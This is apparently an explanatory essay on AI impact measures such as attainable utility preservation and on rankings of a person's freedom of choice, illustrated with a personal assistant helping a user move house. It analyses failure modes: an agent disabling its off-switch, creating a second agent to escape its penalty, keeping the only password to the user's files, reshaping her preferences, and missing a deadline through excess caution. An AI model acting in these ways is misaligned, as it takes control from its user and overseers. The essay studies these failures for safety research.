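Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the reason side effects matter at all, which is that someone may want the agent to do another task later in the same place. They gave the agent an extra reward for being able to do such tasks:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

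In each future task $i$, the agent has to reach one particular state. $F(i)$ is the probability of that task, which is the same for every state in the experiments, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to get there from $s$. The method assumes that the current task has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at any given step, so $D(s)$ is $1-\gamma$ until the task is over and 1 after that.

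Rewarding an agent for having options brings back its incentive to interfere. The paper's smallest example has two states, which can be thought of as food on the table and food eaten. The world passes permanently from the first to the second unless the agent prevents it. Both states are still possible while the food is on the table, so the agent gains by guarding it whenever $F(\text{table}) > (1-\gamma)F(\text{eaten})$, where $F$ is the probability of a future task that needs the given state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent will keep people away from the food unless tasks that need it eaten are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks that need it on the table.

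To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues added an imaginary second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if both could complete it, and the slower one sets the value:

$$V_i^*(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right]$$

The agent now earns no extra reward for guarding the food, because the imaginary agent let someone eat it. In deterministic environments, this change gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, and the paper proves that no policy can earn more of the extra reward than the baseline policy. The paper leaves stochastic environments for later work.

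In the experiments, the agent without a baseline interfered with the sushi in every episode, and the agent with one never did. Both avoided the side effects on the other boards where the researchers could calculate the values exactly. An agent rewarded only for reversibility failed whenever its task required an irreversible action. In a puzzle where it had to collect three coins, which vanish when collected, it also pushed all three boxes into places where they got stuck. The exact future-task method ran out of memory on that puzzle. An agent that used a small neural network to estimate the values still left about one box stuck per episode.

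The 2020 paper also argues against the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the expected breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, a broken vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the outcome is instead compared with a world where the agent never left the house, the agent has a reason to close the door.

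But that baseline led the earlier agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and returning the vase both undo something the agent did, and neither baseline distinguishes the sensible reversal from the absurd one. The difference lies in the task, since someone wanted the vase saved and nobody wanted the door left open. If Maya's assistant starts a free trial of a storage service that will begin charging in a month, it should cancel the trial, but if it gives notice on her lease, it should let the notice stand.

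### How AUP works

Relative reachability treats every state as an equally good goal. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with reward functions, which can represent richer goals, such as keeping a room tidy for a week.

The designer starts with the task's reward function $R$, which probably leaves things out, and adds a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. None of these has to be the function the designer should have written. For each one, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the most reward it could still collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which it changes these values, compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

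$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

The absolute value makes the penalty apply to gaining abilities as well as losing them. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch, which raises every $Q_i$ because the agent can collect no reward under any function after a shutdown. Turner's first post on the method, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, proves that an agent can't change how well it could do at its own goal without also changing how well it could do at some other goal. However, the proof covers every goal a computer could score, and a practical auxiliary set contains only a few.

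The size of the penalty depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. AUP therefore divides it by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing for a step:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

The agent then trains on the task reward minus the scaled penalty:

$$R_{\text{AUP}} = R - \lambda \times \frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}$$

The designer chooses $\lambda$, which Turner and colleagues loosely interpret as how wrong the designer thinks $R$ might be.

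Suppose Maya's assistant is clearing old files from her laptop, and its three auxiliary functions reward it for keeping her calendar, retrieving her old documents and booking her travel. Deleting the files earns slightly more reward than archiving them because it is quicker.

| Action | Task reward | Auxiliary values | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale | Score at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | (10, 8, 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
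| Delete | 1.0 | (10, 2, 6) | 6 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Archive | 0.9 | (10, 7.4, 6) | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.88 |

The scale is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. Archiving scores $0.9 - 0.025\lambda$, which exceeds the alternative's $1 - 0.25\lambda$ once $\lambda$ is above about 0.44. If $\lambda$ is above 36, archiving scores worse than doing nothing, so the laptop stays full. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that early mistakes are on the cautious side.

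One of the functions in this example happens to concern documents. AUP's more ambitious claim is that the designer doesn't have to choose relevant functions. An action that ruins the agent's ability to achieve one goal usually affects its ability to achieve many others, so even random functions should detect it.

### The experiments of 2019 and 2020

Turner and colleagues first tested this on five gridworlds. For each trial they drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random. The main AUP agent had a perfect model of the board and planned nine steps ahead. The table shows which agents avoided the side effect on each board.

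| Agent | Didn't wedge the crate in a corner | Didn't bump into a person | Left the off-switch alone | Didn't put the rescued vase back | Let the pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
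| AUP, penalty on losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without a model of the board | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The relative reachability agent used the older inaction baseline and was penalized only for losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and was also penalized for gains. The table therefore supports those two design choices more than it supports using attainable utility instead of reachability. The better evidence for AUP's central idea is that as few as five random auxiliary functions were enough to protect the crate on the crate board. If abilities didn't rise and fall together, the researchers would have needed to draw a huge number of functions before one happened to protect it.

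These boards had only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the agent in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earned reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones, and disturbing the fragile green patterns nearby did not affect its reward. The paper measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have developed without the agent.

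AUP caused fewer side effects than the same learning algorithm without a penalty on all four tasks. It caused 28% as many on the easiest building task. On a task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% as many and earned 11% more reward. The results were weaker on the other two tasks. AUP caused 63% as many side effects and earned less reward on a more crowded building board, and it caused three-quarters as many side effects on the task of removing red cells.

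A cruder penalty, which counted how many cells had changed since the start, limited side effects about as well as AUP or better in the three tasks where no new cells appeared at random. But agents trained with it earned less reward on all three. When cells did appear at random, they usually earned none, while agents trained with AUP could still do the task.

AUP did this with only one auxiliary reward function. To produce it, the agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network called an autoencoder learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, so it carried some information about how the boards differed, although Turner and colleagues describe the function as randomly generated. When they used a random formula instead, AUP did worse on most tasks but still avoided 48% of the side effects on the task with random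 new cells. Using four or eight auxiliary functions didn't improve results the way extra functions had on the small boards, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. With a large enough $\lambda$, the agent stopped moving.

### Deadlines, second agents and a bucket of water

Doing nothing never incurs a penalty in AUP, which is a problem when doing nothing is harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest using "follow the road" as the baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

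Maya's lease has the same problem on 30 June, her last day for giving notice. The assistant is penalised for sending the letter, because doing so changes what it can attain, but not for letting the deadline pass. A high $\lambda$ would therefore push it towards missing the deadline, which commits her to the flat for another year.

The penalty also covers only the agent it is applied to. *Appendix*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes how an agent could build a second agent that becomes very powerful without changing the first agent's attainable utility. Turner replied that this was the main unsolved problem in measuring impact. If Maya's assistant handed part of her move to another program, the penalty might not count what that program did.

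Armstrong objects more broadly that these methods can't work without some knowledge of what people care about. In *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019), a robot can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it. If people only want a bucket of water, refilling it from the pool undoes the harm. If a factory has carefully balanced the salts in the water, refilling the bucket won't be enough. If the water is from the last bath someone's husband took before he died, nobody can replace it. Always avoiding the bucket wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any action does irreversible harm to some conceivable goal, and a robot that avoided all such actions would do almost nothing.

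In the comments on the post, Michael Cohen argued that AUP could distinguish some of these cases by itself. Salts that are expensive to balance are expensive to replace, so losing the water would do more damage to goals that use it. That helps with the factory but not with the bathwater, which matters to one person for a reason that few random goals would reflect. Krakovna replied that designers can give some states more weight than others, and that an agent can partly infer those weights from how people have arranged their surroundings. She thought an impact measure could use information about human preferences as long as it needed less than learning everything people value would require, and Armstrong agreed.

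Turner thought the objection missed the point, because AUP aims to stop an agent from taking so much power that people can no longer get it to do what they want. That may be a good answer about catastrophes, but it doesn't help much with a personal assistant. If Maya's laptop holds a voice message from her late grandmother, an assistant could delete it without gaining any power over Maya, since it is one small file among thousands and hardly any goal depends on it.

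### The agent's options and the user's

All these formulas measure what the agent can do. $N_i$ is the number of steps the agent needs, and $Q_i$ is the reward the agent could collect. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner considers measuring what humanity can attain, calls that "pretty complicated", and uses the agent's own attainable utility as a proxy.

The proxy works when the agent and the user lose the same options. If the assistant erases Maya's only copy of a tax record, neither of them can produce it. But an assistant can have access that its user lacks. Suppose it clears her laptop by moving the files to an online account and keeps the only password. This takes slightly less work than archiving them properly, so its reward is 0.95. The assistant can still fetch any document, so its auxiliary values stay at (10, 8, 6) and it incurs no penalty. At $\lambda = 0.67$, this scores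 0.95, compared with 0.88 for archiving and 0.83 for deleting. AUP therefore gives the highest score to the action that leaves Maya unable to open any of her own files. Raising $\lambda$ widens that action's lead over archiving, which carries a small penalty.

Turner accepts that preserving an agent's abilities doesn't necessarily preserve anyone else's. He replies that the agent should also be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them. If an agent keeps its own options open and lets people use it freely for their own ends, its options are in effect theirs. Maya could then ask the assistant for her tax record. This seems fine while the assistant is running and does what she asks, but it makes her dependent on it. She would lose her files if the service closed, and she couldn't easily move to another assistant, an option she might also want.

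Turner later proposed a standard that measures the person's abilities directly. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals $G$ if turning it on doesn't make the person worse at achieving any of them:

$$V_P(\text{on}) \ge V_P(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } P \text{ in } G$$

Here $V_P$ is how well the person would do if they pursued goal $P$ as well as their actual knowledge and skill allow. The assistant with the only password fails this test, because Maya could open her files herself before she turned the assistant on. The test also covers manipulation, because an assistant that steers her into the same flat no matter what she was looking for obstructs most of the preferences she might have had.

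The set of goals needs some limits, since any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever turns on an AI. The comparison also depends on what would have happened without the AI. If Maya's laptop was about to fail and destroy her files, an assistant that erased them first would pass. Turner means non-obstruction as a way to think about what people want from an AI, and doesn't claim that anyone could calculate what a person would do for every goal. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses non-obstruction formally alongside a related property, shutdown instructability, and shows that shutdown instructability implies that people keep their autonomy and that the agent avoids harming its user.

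### Scoring the effect on others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticised relative reachability, future tasks and AUP for considering only the agent's own future abilities. Their agent instead receives a reward for how well others can do after it has finished. When it reaches a final state $s'$, its reward is

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

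where $r_1$ is its own task reward, each $V$ is a guess about how much another agent could achieve from $s'$, and $P(V)$ is the probability of that guess. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's own reward and other agents' prospects count.

This formula rewards the agent for improving other agents' prospects, which corresponds to what the first section called enlargement. A variant closer to restraint replaces $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so the agent loses by making others worse off but gains nothing by making them better off. In one example, several agents want to play with a doll. The acting agent leaves the doll closer to most of the others under the original formula, but under the variant it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would put it further from one of them.

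In another experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a factory that had only one key. Each lost a point for every step. When the first agent ignored the second, it left with the key and scored −24, while the second couldn't finish and scored −123. When the first gave some weight, $\alpha_2$, to the second's reward, it put the key back on its way out. Returning the key lowered its own score by one point, to −25, and raised the second's by 90, to −33, so it did this once $\alpha_2$ was above 1/90. With $\alpha_2$ above 1, it let the other agent go first and the scores were reversed. A small weight was enough to produce nearly all the benefit, though the researchers designed the environment to produce this result.

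An agent judged only on its own abilities would have no reason to return the key, since it can do more with the key than without it. The same is true of the password to Maya's files, but an assistant that scored what Maya could do in the future would have a reason to give her the password.

It is hard for the agent to know what Maya's prospects are. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent already has reasonable guesses about what others value and can do, and they don't address how it would get them. They also note that their restrained variant can allow an agent to cause harm and then do just enough good to make up for it. If one $V$ covers Maya's whole life, a cheaper van could offset the loss of her photographs. Different people's rewards may not be on the same scale, and the choice of weights can hurt a bystander. When the acting agent gave heavy weight to one agent's garden,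 it built a fence that forced another agent to take a longer route.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Later work has mostly used AUP as one part of a larger design. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate objectives: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off-switch, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The low-impact objective is a version of AUP that works with the agent's beliefs about the world. The objectives have a strict order of priority, so no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. This design fits Turner's reply, since deference is a separate objective and doesn't have to come from AUP.

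*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) identifies three limits of AUP. The agent has to work out the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, which takes a lot of computation. Designers have no principled way to choose $\lambda$ for the level of safety they want. AUP also doesn't guarantee any limit on how often the agent does harm.

Their method keeps the form of the penalty but allows any scoring function in place of the $Q_i$, including another language model's rating of an action. In each state, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

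$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\big|$$

where $U$ is its own rating of the action, the $q_i$ are the outside scores and $a_0$ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. After each step, the method adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the step did harm and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha$ at 5%, one harmful step raises $\lambda$ by $0.95\eta$ and each harmless step lowers it by $0.05\eta$, so 19 harmless steps cancel one harmful one. If the agent does harm more often than one step in twenty, $\lambda$ rises until the agent chooses only the default. Overman and Bayati assume that the default never does harm, which lets them prove that the long-run rate of harm won't exceed $\alpha$, whatever situations the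 agent meets.

They compared the new method with ordinary AUP on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on animals, which were common in summer and scarce in winter. With settings that gave nearly equal rates of harm (22.9% of steps for the new method and 22.5% for AUP), the new method earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP. Its rate of harm also varied much less between runs.

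In two 70-step demonstrations, the new method did less harm than AUP in summer (61 animals against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), and slightly more in total. Overman and Bayati defend the winter result on the grounds that each step endangered fewer animals and the agent explored 36 squares, compared with 19 for AUP. That defense is reasonable if the designer wants to limit how often harm happens, but the result shows that a target rate doesn't limit total harm.

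For an assistant like Maya's, the guarantee has two weaknesses. It depends on a harmless default, which she doesn't have on 30 June. It also reacts to harm only after it has happened. That suits small, frequent mistakes, such as booking vans with poor refund terms, but erasing even one laptop is unacceptable, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to rare catastrophes.

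The freedom it gives in choosing scores may be more useful. One of the $q_i$ could measure what Maya can still do, which AUP's values never measured. In the animal experiment, however, the scores were still the agent's own attainable values, with one auxiliary goal for each species.

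## Which of a person's options should count?

Scoring what Maya can still do requires deciding which options count and how much. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly to compare how free different people are.

Suppose Maya has to move her furniture 200 miles, and her assistant can leave her with either of two option sets:

- **Set A:** a red van, a blue van of the same model, or a bicycle trailer.
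- **Set B:** the same red van, or a removal firm.

She would currently take the red van because it is cheap and she likes driving. Set B still seems better to have, since the firm could move her if she hurt her back. But several well-known rankings put set A first or rank the two sets equally.

### Counting

The simplest ranking counts the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), two economists, proved that anyone who accepts three mild-looking axioms has to rank sets this way. Write $A \succeq B$ if set $A$ offers at least as much freedom of choice as set $B$, $A \succ B$ if it offers more, and $A \sim B$ if they offer the same. The axioms are:

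1. *No choice.* $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$ for any two options. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is.
2. *Some choice.* $\{x, y\} \succ \{x\}$. Two options offer more freedom than one.
3. *Independence.* If $z$ is in neither set, then $A \succeq B$ exactly when $A \cup \{z\} \succeq B \cup \{z\}$. Adding the same option to both sets, or removing it from both, leaves their order unchanged.

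The proof starts with four options $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The "no choice" condition gives $\{w\} \sim \{y\}$, and adding $x$ to both sets gives $\{w, x\} \sim \{x, y\}$. The same condition gives $\{x\} \sim \{z\}$, and adding $y$ to both gives $\{x, y\} \sim \{y, z\}$. So $\{w, x\} \sim \{y, z\}$, although the two pairs share no options. Repeating the argument shows that any two sets of the same size tie. The "some choice" and independence conditions then imply that adding an option always improves a set, so a larger set always ranks above a smaller one.

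Set A therefore ranks above set B, by three options to two. The blue van counts as much as the removal firm, and so does the bicycle trailer, even though it is no use for moving a bed 200 miles. Pattanaik and Xu themselves recognised the problem with near-duplicates, giving the example of adding a red car to a set that already contains a blue one.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traced the problem to the no-choice axiom, which rules out any information about what the options are like. He did this by weakening the other two axioms. He let adding a second option leave freedom unchanged, and he let two unequal sets become equal when both gain the same option. The only rankings that then satisfied all three axioms count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. Such a ranking would stop an assistant from piling up vans, but it would still treat a trailer as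 equal to a van.

One fix is to merge equivalent options before counting them. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) treats two outcomes as the same if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. If nobody in Maya's position could care about the colour of a van, the red and blue vans become one option, the trailer still counts, and the sets tie at two each.

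Basteck and Lojkine also prove a result that offers a decent defence of counting. If every possible ranking of the outcomes is equally likely to be the person's own, having more options gives her a better chance of getting something she ranks highly. Maya's two sets contain four different options between them, so set A would include her favourite of the four 75% of the time and set B 50%. Counting is therefore a sensible rule for an assistant that knows nothing about what people want, but Maya's assistant knows that hardly anyone wants to tow a wardrobe behind a bicycle.

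### Maya's own preferences

If the assistant knows what Maya likes, it could rank each set by the best option in it. Both sets contain the red van, so they tie. Economists usually value a consumer's choices this way, which implies that the consumer would be no worse off if every option except the favourite disappeared. Sen (1987) objected to this implication in *Freedom of Choice*, using the example of fasting. A person who fasts and a person who has no food both go hungry, but only the first could have eaten. Taking the food away would change what the faster is doing, even though she never meant to eat it.

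Sen wanted preferences to matter but not to be all that matters, and economists have tried several ways of combining the quality of options with their quantity. One is to compare the best option in each set and break ties by counting. This again ranks set A higher, because of the spare van and the trailer. Another is to average the two, but Foster shows that this has a different fault. Suppose an option's score is the number of options it beats or equals, and a set's score is the average of its size and its best option's score. A set of three whose best option scores 7 gets 5, and a set of four whose best option scores 5 gets 4.5. Adding an option that scores 8 to both sets reverses their order, since the smaller set rises to 6 and the larger to 6.5.

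Ranking options by a person's current preferences also rewards an assistant for changing those preferences. In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) repeats an old argument about a prisoner who wants to be outside. If freedom meant getting what you want, he could free himself by learning to like his cell. Similarly, an assistant scored on how well Maya's options suit her could do well by talking her into liking the only flat it had found.

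### The preferences a reasonable person might have

Another approach considers every preference a reasonable person might have. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu call an option *essential* in a set if removing it would reduce the person's freedom. On this approach, that means at least one of those preferences would make it the best choice in the set. To compare two sets, they pool the options, find the essential ones, and count how many each set has.

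Some reasonable people would drive a van and others would pay a firm, so both options are essential. If nobody would choose the trailer or care about a van's colour, set B has two essential options and the other set has one. B therefore ranks higher, which matches the ordinary judgement, but this result is fragile. If even one reasonable person prefers blue vans, the blue van becomes essential and the sets tie.

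The ranking can also be circular. Suppose everyone would rather have a studio flat than any of three rooms in shared houses, but people disagree about how two country cottages compare with the studio and the rooms. The three rooms beat the two cottages by three to two, because each of the five suits somebody. The cottages beat the studio by two to one. But the studio beats the rooms, because nobody would take a room if the studio were available. An assistant following this rule could swap the rooms for the studio, the studio for the cottages, and the cottages for the rooms, and score each swap as a gain.

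Foster discusses a more cautious rule, which ranks one set above another only if no preference on the list conflicts with that order. Its rankings can't be circular, and it puts set B first as long as nobody would choose the trailer. If the list includes the preferences of one keen long-distance cyclist, the rule doesn't rank the two sets. That may be the right result when the assistant doesn't know whether Maya is that cyclist, because the assistant can ask her.

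Limiting the list to "reasonable" preferences also creates a risk for anyone with unusual tastes. If Maya is the keen cyclist and the list leaves out her preferences, an assistant could give away her trailer and record no loss. The list needs to include her own preferences, however odd they are.

### Diversity and overall freedom

A removal firm seems to add more than a blue van does because it is a different kind of thing, so perhaps a ranking should measure how different the options are. The result depends on which differences count. Set A is more varied by type of vehicle, since a bicycle is less like a van than one van is like another, but set B is more varied by who does the driving and lifting, since every option in set A leaves the work to Maya. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, examined several ways of building diversity into a ranking without using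 preferences, and found in each case that no ranking could meet all the conditions he set.

The philosopher Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), defends a measure of freedom that ignores how good a person's options are. He argues that freedom is valuable beyond the particular things it lets people do. On his measure, a person's overall freedom is roughly the share of all conceivable combinations of actions that other people don't prevent them from performing. He describes actions physically, by their extent in space and time, so listing "take the van at nine" and "take the van at ten" as separate options doesn't add freedom.

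*Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* describes the main challenge to this approach. A more diverse set of freedoms seems to offer more freedom, but whether two options differ significantly seems to depend on what people value. Carter argues that his measure can account for diversity without judging value. Even if he is right about societies, physical extent is a poor guide for an assistant. Deleting the voice message from Maya's late grandmother would barely reduce her measured freedom, while losing the trailer would reduce it much more because it would rule out weeks of possible cycling.

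| Ranking | What it compares | More options |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | Three against two | A |
| Maya's current favourite | The red van in both | Tie |
| Her favourite, with ties broken by number | The red van, then three against two | A |
| Preferences of reasonable people | A van against a van and a firm | B |
| Diversity by vehicle | Van and bicycle against two kinds of van | A |
| Diversity by who does the work | Maya against Maya or a firm | B |
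| Carter's overall freedom | Physical range of what she could do | Probably A |

Both rankings that put set B first depend on a judgement about what matters to people moving house. An assistant has to make some judgement like this, but it can let Maya correct it.

### Formal options and real ones

So far we have assumed that Maya could take any option on the list, but she might be allowed to hire a van and have no driving licence. Sen developed the *capability approach* to describe what people can actually do, rather than what the rules permit or what they own. He uses *functionings* to mean the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well fed or moving about freely. Maya's *capability set* contains all the combinations of functionings she could achieve.

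Two people with identical bicycles don't have the same ability to get about if one of them can't ride. Asking how satisfied they are may not reveal the difference, because people often come to terms with what they lack. Income can also be misleading. In 1984, South Africa's income per head was about six and a half times Sri Lanka's, yet life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka.

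The approach needs a view of which functionings matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten central capabilities, while Sen has declined to settle on one and holds that weighting them is "inescapably evaluational". *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* does without a list by treating every possible goal alike, so a person who can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty scores $\log_2 k$. This still counts options, though on a logarithmic scale, so near-duplicate goals will inflate the score unless the model's builder merges them first.

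A personal assistant has an easier job than a government because it only needs to know which options matter to one person. Maya could tell it in a minute that she cares about her photographs, her tax records, having somewhere to live and keeping enough money for a deposit. She would forget some things, so the assistant would still need sensible defaults for those.

### Money, shame and other people's consent

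Some economists would say that a person who can't pay for something is still free to buy it. Frank Knight thought it "a clear misuse of words" to call being unable to pay a loss of freedom, and preferred to call it a loss of power. Sen replied that the label hardly matters if we give that inability its proper weight. He pointed out that people have starved in major famines where food was fairly plentiful and nobody had violated anyone's legal rights, because they had no means of getting the food.

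For an assistant, money matters most because spending it on one option can rule out others. Suppose Maya has 2,300 pounds and needs 2,000 for the deposit on a new flat. Booking a van for 300 pounds would leave her exactly enough, but an assistant that looked only at her van options would choose the refundable booking for 400 and leave her 100 short. Because she may be able to afford each purchase alone but not all of them together, the assistant has to judge which combinations she can afford, much as Carter's measure accounts for which actions are possible in combination.

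Shame can make an option worse without removing it. Maya could save on a hotel by sleeping on a former partner's sofa. Sen takes from Adam Smith the idea that people need to be able to appear in public without shame, and that this takes better clothes in some societies than in others. On this view the sofa is a real option, but Maya would lose some self-respect by using it, and only she can say how much she would mind. The sofa therefore doesn't replace the hotel, and an assistant that cancelled the hotel because she "still had somewhere to sleep" would have miscounted her options.

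People disagree about whether an option counts if it depends on someone else's consent. Basteck and Lojkine define a person's menu as everything she could get by changing what she asks for, given what other people want. If Maya's landlord would let her withdraw her notice, staying in the flat is on her menu. Pettit would say that this isn't enough for freedom. If she can stay only because the landlord likes her, she could lose the option by annoying him, and she might have to flatter him to keep it.

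The two views apply to different questions. To estimate what Maya can probably do next week, the assistant needs to know how likely the landlord is to agree. But a written right to withdraw within two weeks is worth more to her than an equally reliable friendly promise, because she can use it without staying on good terms with him. Pettit accepts that dependence on favour comes in degrees, so an assistant could count the promise as a weaker option rather than ignore it.

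Basteck and Lojkine also distinguish freedom, a person's influence over her own outcomes, from power, her influence over other people's. If Maya knows her sister's email password, she can do things she otherwise couldn't, but an assistant has no reason to preserve that ability.

### Forgotten, distant and regretted options

Maya's laptop might hold a scan of her birth certificate that she has forgotten about. If only the options she knows of count, erasing the scan doesn't count as a loss. But if unknown options count in full, the assistant gets no credit for telling her that her lease allows subletting, since she already had that option. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* bases its estimate of what people can attain on how they would actually behave, including their mistakes. This gives the assistant a reason to tell her about subletting but protects the scan only to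 the extent that she is likely to look for it. An assistant would do better to count every option that exists when it might destroy something, but only the options Maya knows she can use when it claims to have added one.

The same paper discounts goals that take longer to reach, because they may stop mattering. At a discount of 1% a day, an option Maya will use in a year keeps under 3% of its weight, and a tax record she will need in three years keeps almost none. At 0.1% a day, the tax record keeps about a third. A single rate is unlikely to suit both a van booking and a tax record, so for each kind of option, the assistant should look as far ahead as the user might plausibly use it.

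Like Kreps's theorem, every ranking above assumes that an extra option never makes a set worse. Foster points out that this assumption depends on who will choose from the set. If an enemy picked from your set, you would want as few bad options in it as possible. People who lock up their savings to guard against their own later impulses are in a similar position.

It is risky for an assistant to decide by itself which options Maya would regret having. *Full-Stack Alignment* warns that an assistant which tries to infer a user's "true" values without principled limits may interpret her behaviour arbitrarily, and suggests asking her instead. Someone who says she wants to live healthily may mean that she wants to enjoy exercise, not improve her blood tests. The safer rule is to exclude options Maya might regret having only if she has asked for that.

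### Options that only the assistant can carry out

Maya may come to rely on her assistant for things she can't do herself, such as searching ten years of email in a minute or negotiating in a language she doesn't speak. These things belong among her options, by the same reasoning Pettit uses to defend Sen against the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" view of people, on which a good life requires them to do everything for themselves. Pettit responds with the case of an unconscious patient whose doctors follow her known wishes about treatment. Her preference decides what happens even though she does nothing.

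Pettit adds two conditions. A person's preference must decide the outcome, whatever she prefers, and this must not depend on anyone's favour. An assistant that would order any groceries except meat fails the first condition. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) uses this case to ask when refusing is coercive. A user who can easily go to a shop or use another assistant isn't coerced, but she might be if everyone had to shop through that one assistant. The second condition is harder for any commercial assistant to meet, since the company behind it can raise the price, change the model or close the service.

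This suggests measuring Maya's options twice, once with the assistant running and once as if it had disappeared. The assistant that kept the only password to her files would look harmless on the first measure but do badly on the second. An assistant that finds her a flat and gives her the landlord's number does well on both.

A usable definition would therefore need to:

1. merge options that no plausible preference would distinguish, and ignore those that nobody, including Maya, would choose;
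2. give weight to whatever she says matters to her, and no credit for changing her mind to suit the options available;
3. count only combinations she can actually afford and carry out, with less weight on those that depend on someone else's goodwill;
4. protect things she has forgotten, for as long as she might plausibly need them;
5. leave out options she would regret only if she has asked for that;
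6. give separate results with and without the assistant;
7. allow the answer that neither set is better, so that the assistant asks her.

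## How can a learning system measure a user's options?

To train an assistant to keep Maya's options open, its developers need a program that turns those options into a number. Economists' rankings start from a list of options, but in real situations a program rarely has one. Some researchers instead measure how much a person's actions determine what happens later, regardless of her goals. Others estimate how likely she would be to achieve each of many goals if she tried.

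### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a single measure of how well placed an animal or robot is. They noticed that sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person in much the same way, by letting them do more later. Counting the available actions gives only a rough measure of this, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. They therefore used information theory, which measures how much a receiver learns from a message.

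Suppose Maya's booking app has four buttons. She presses one, and a friend who sees only the outcome tries to work out which. The *mutual information* between her action $A$ and the outcome $S$ is how much the friend learns about her choice on average, in bits. One bit is the amount learned from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

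Here $H(S)$ is how uncertain the outcome is to someone who doesn't know what she pressed, and $H(S \mid A)$ is how much of that uncertainty remains once they know. The result depends on how often she presses each button, since a friend who knows that she always presses the same one learns nothing by watching. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing could give:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

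Engineers call this maximum the *capacity* of a channel. The channel here runs from her actions to what happens.

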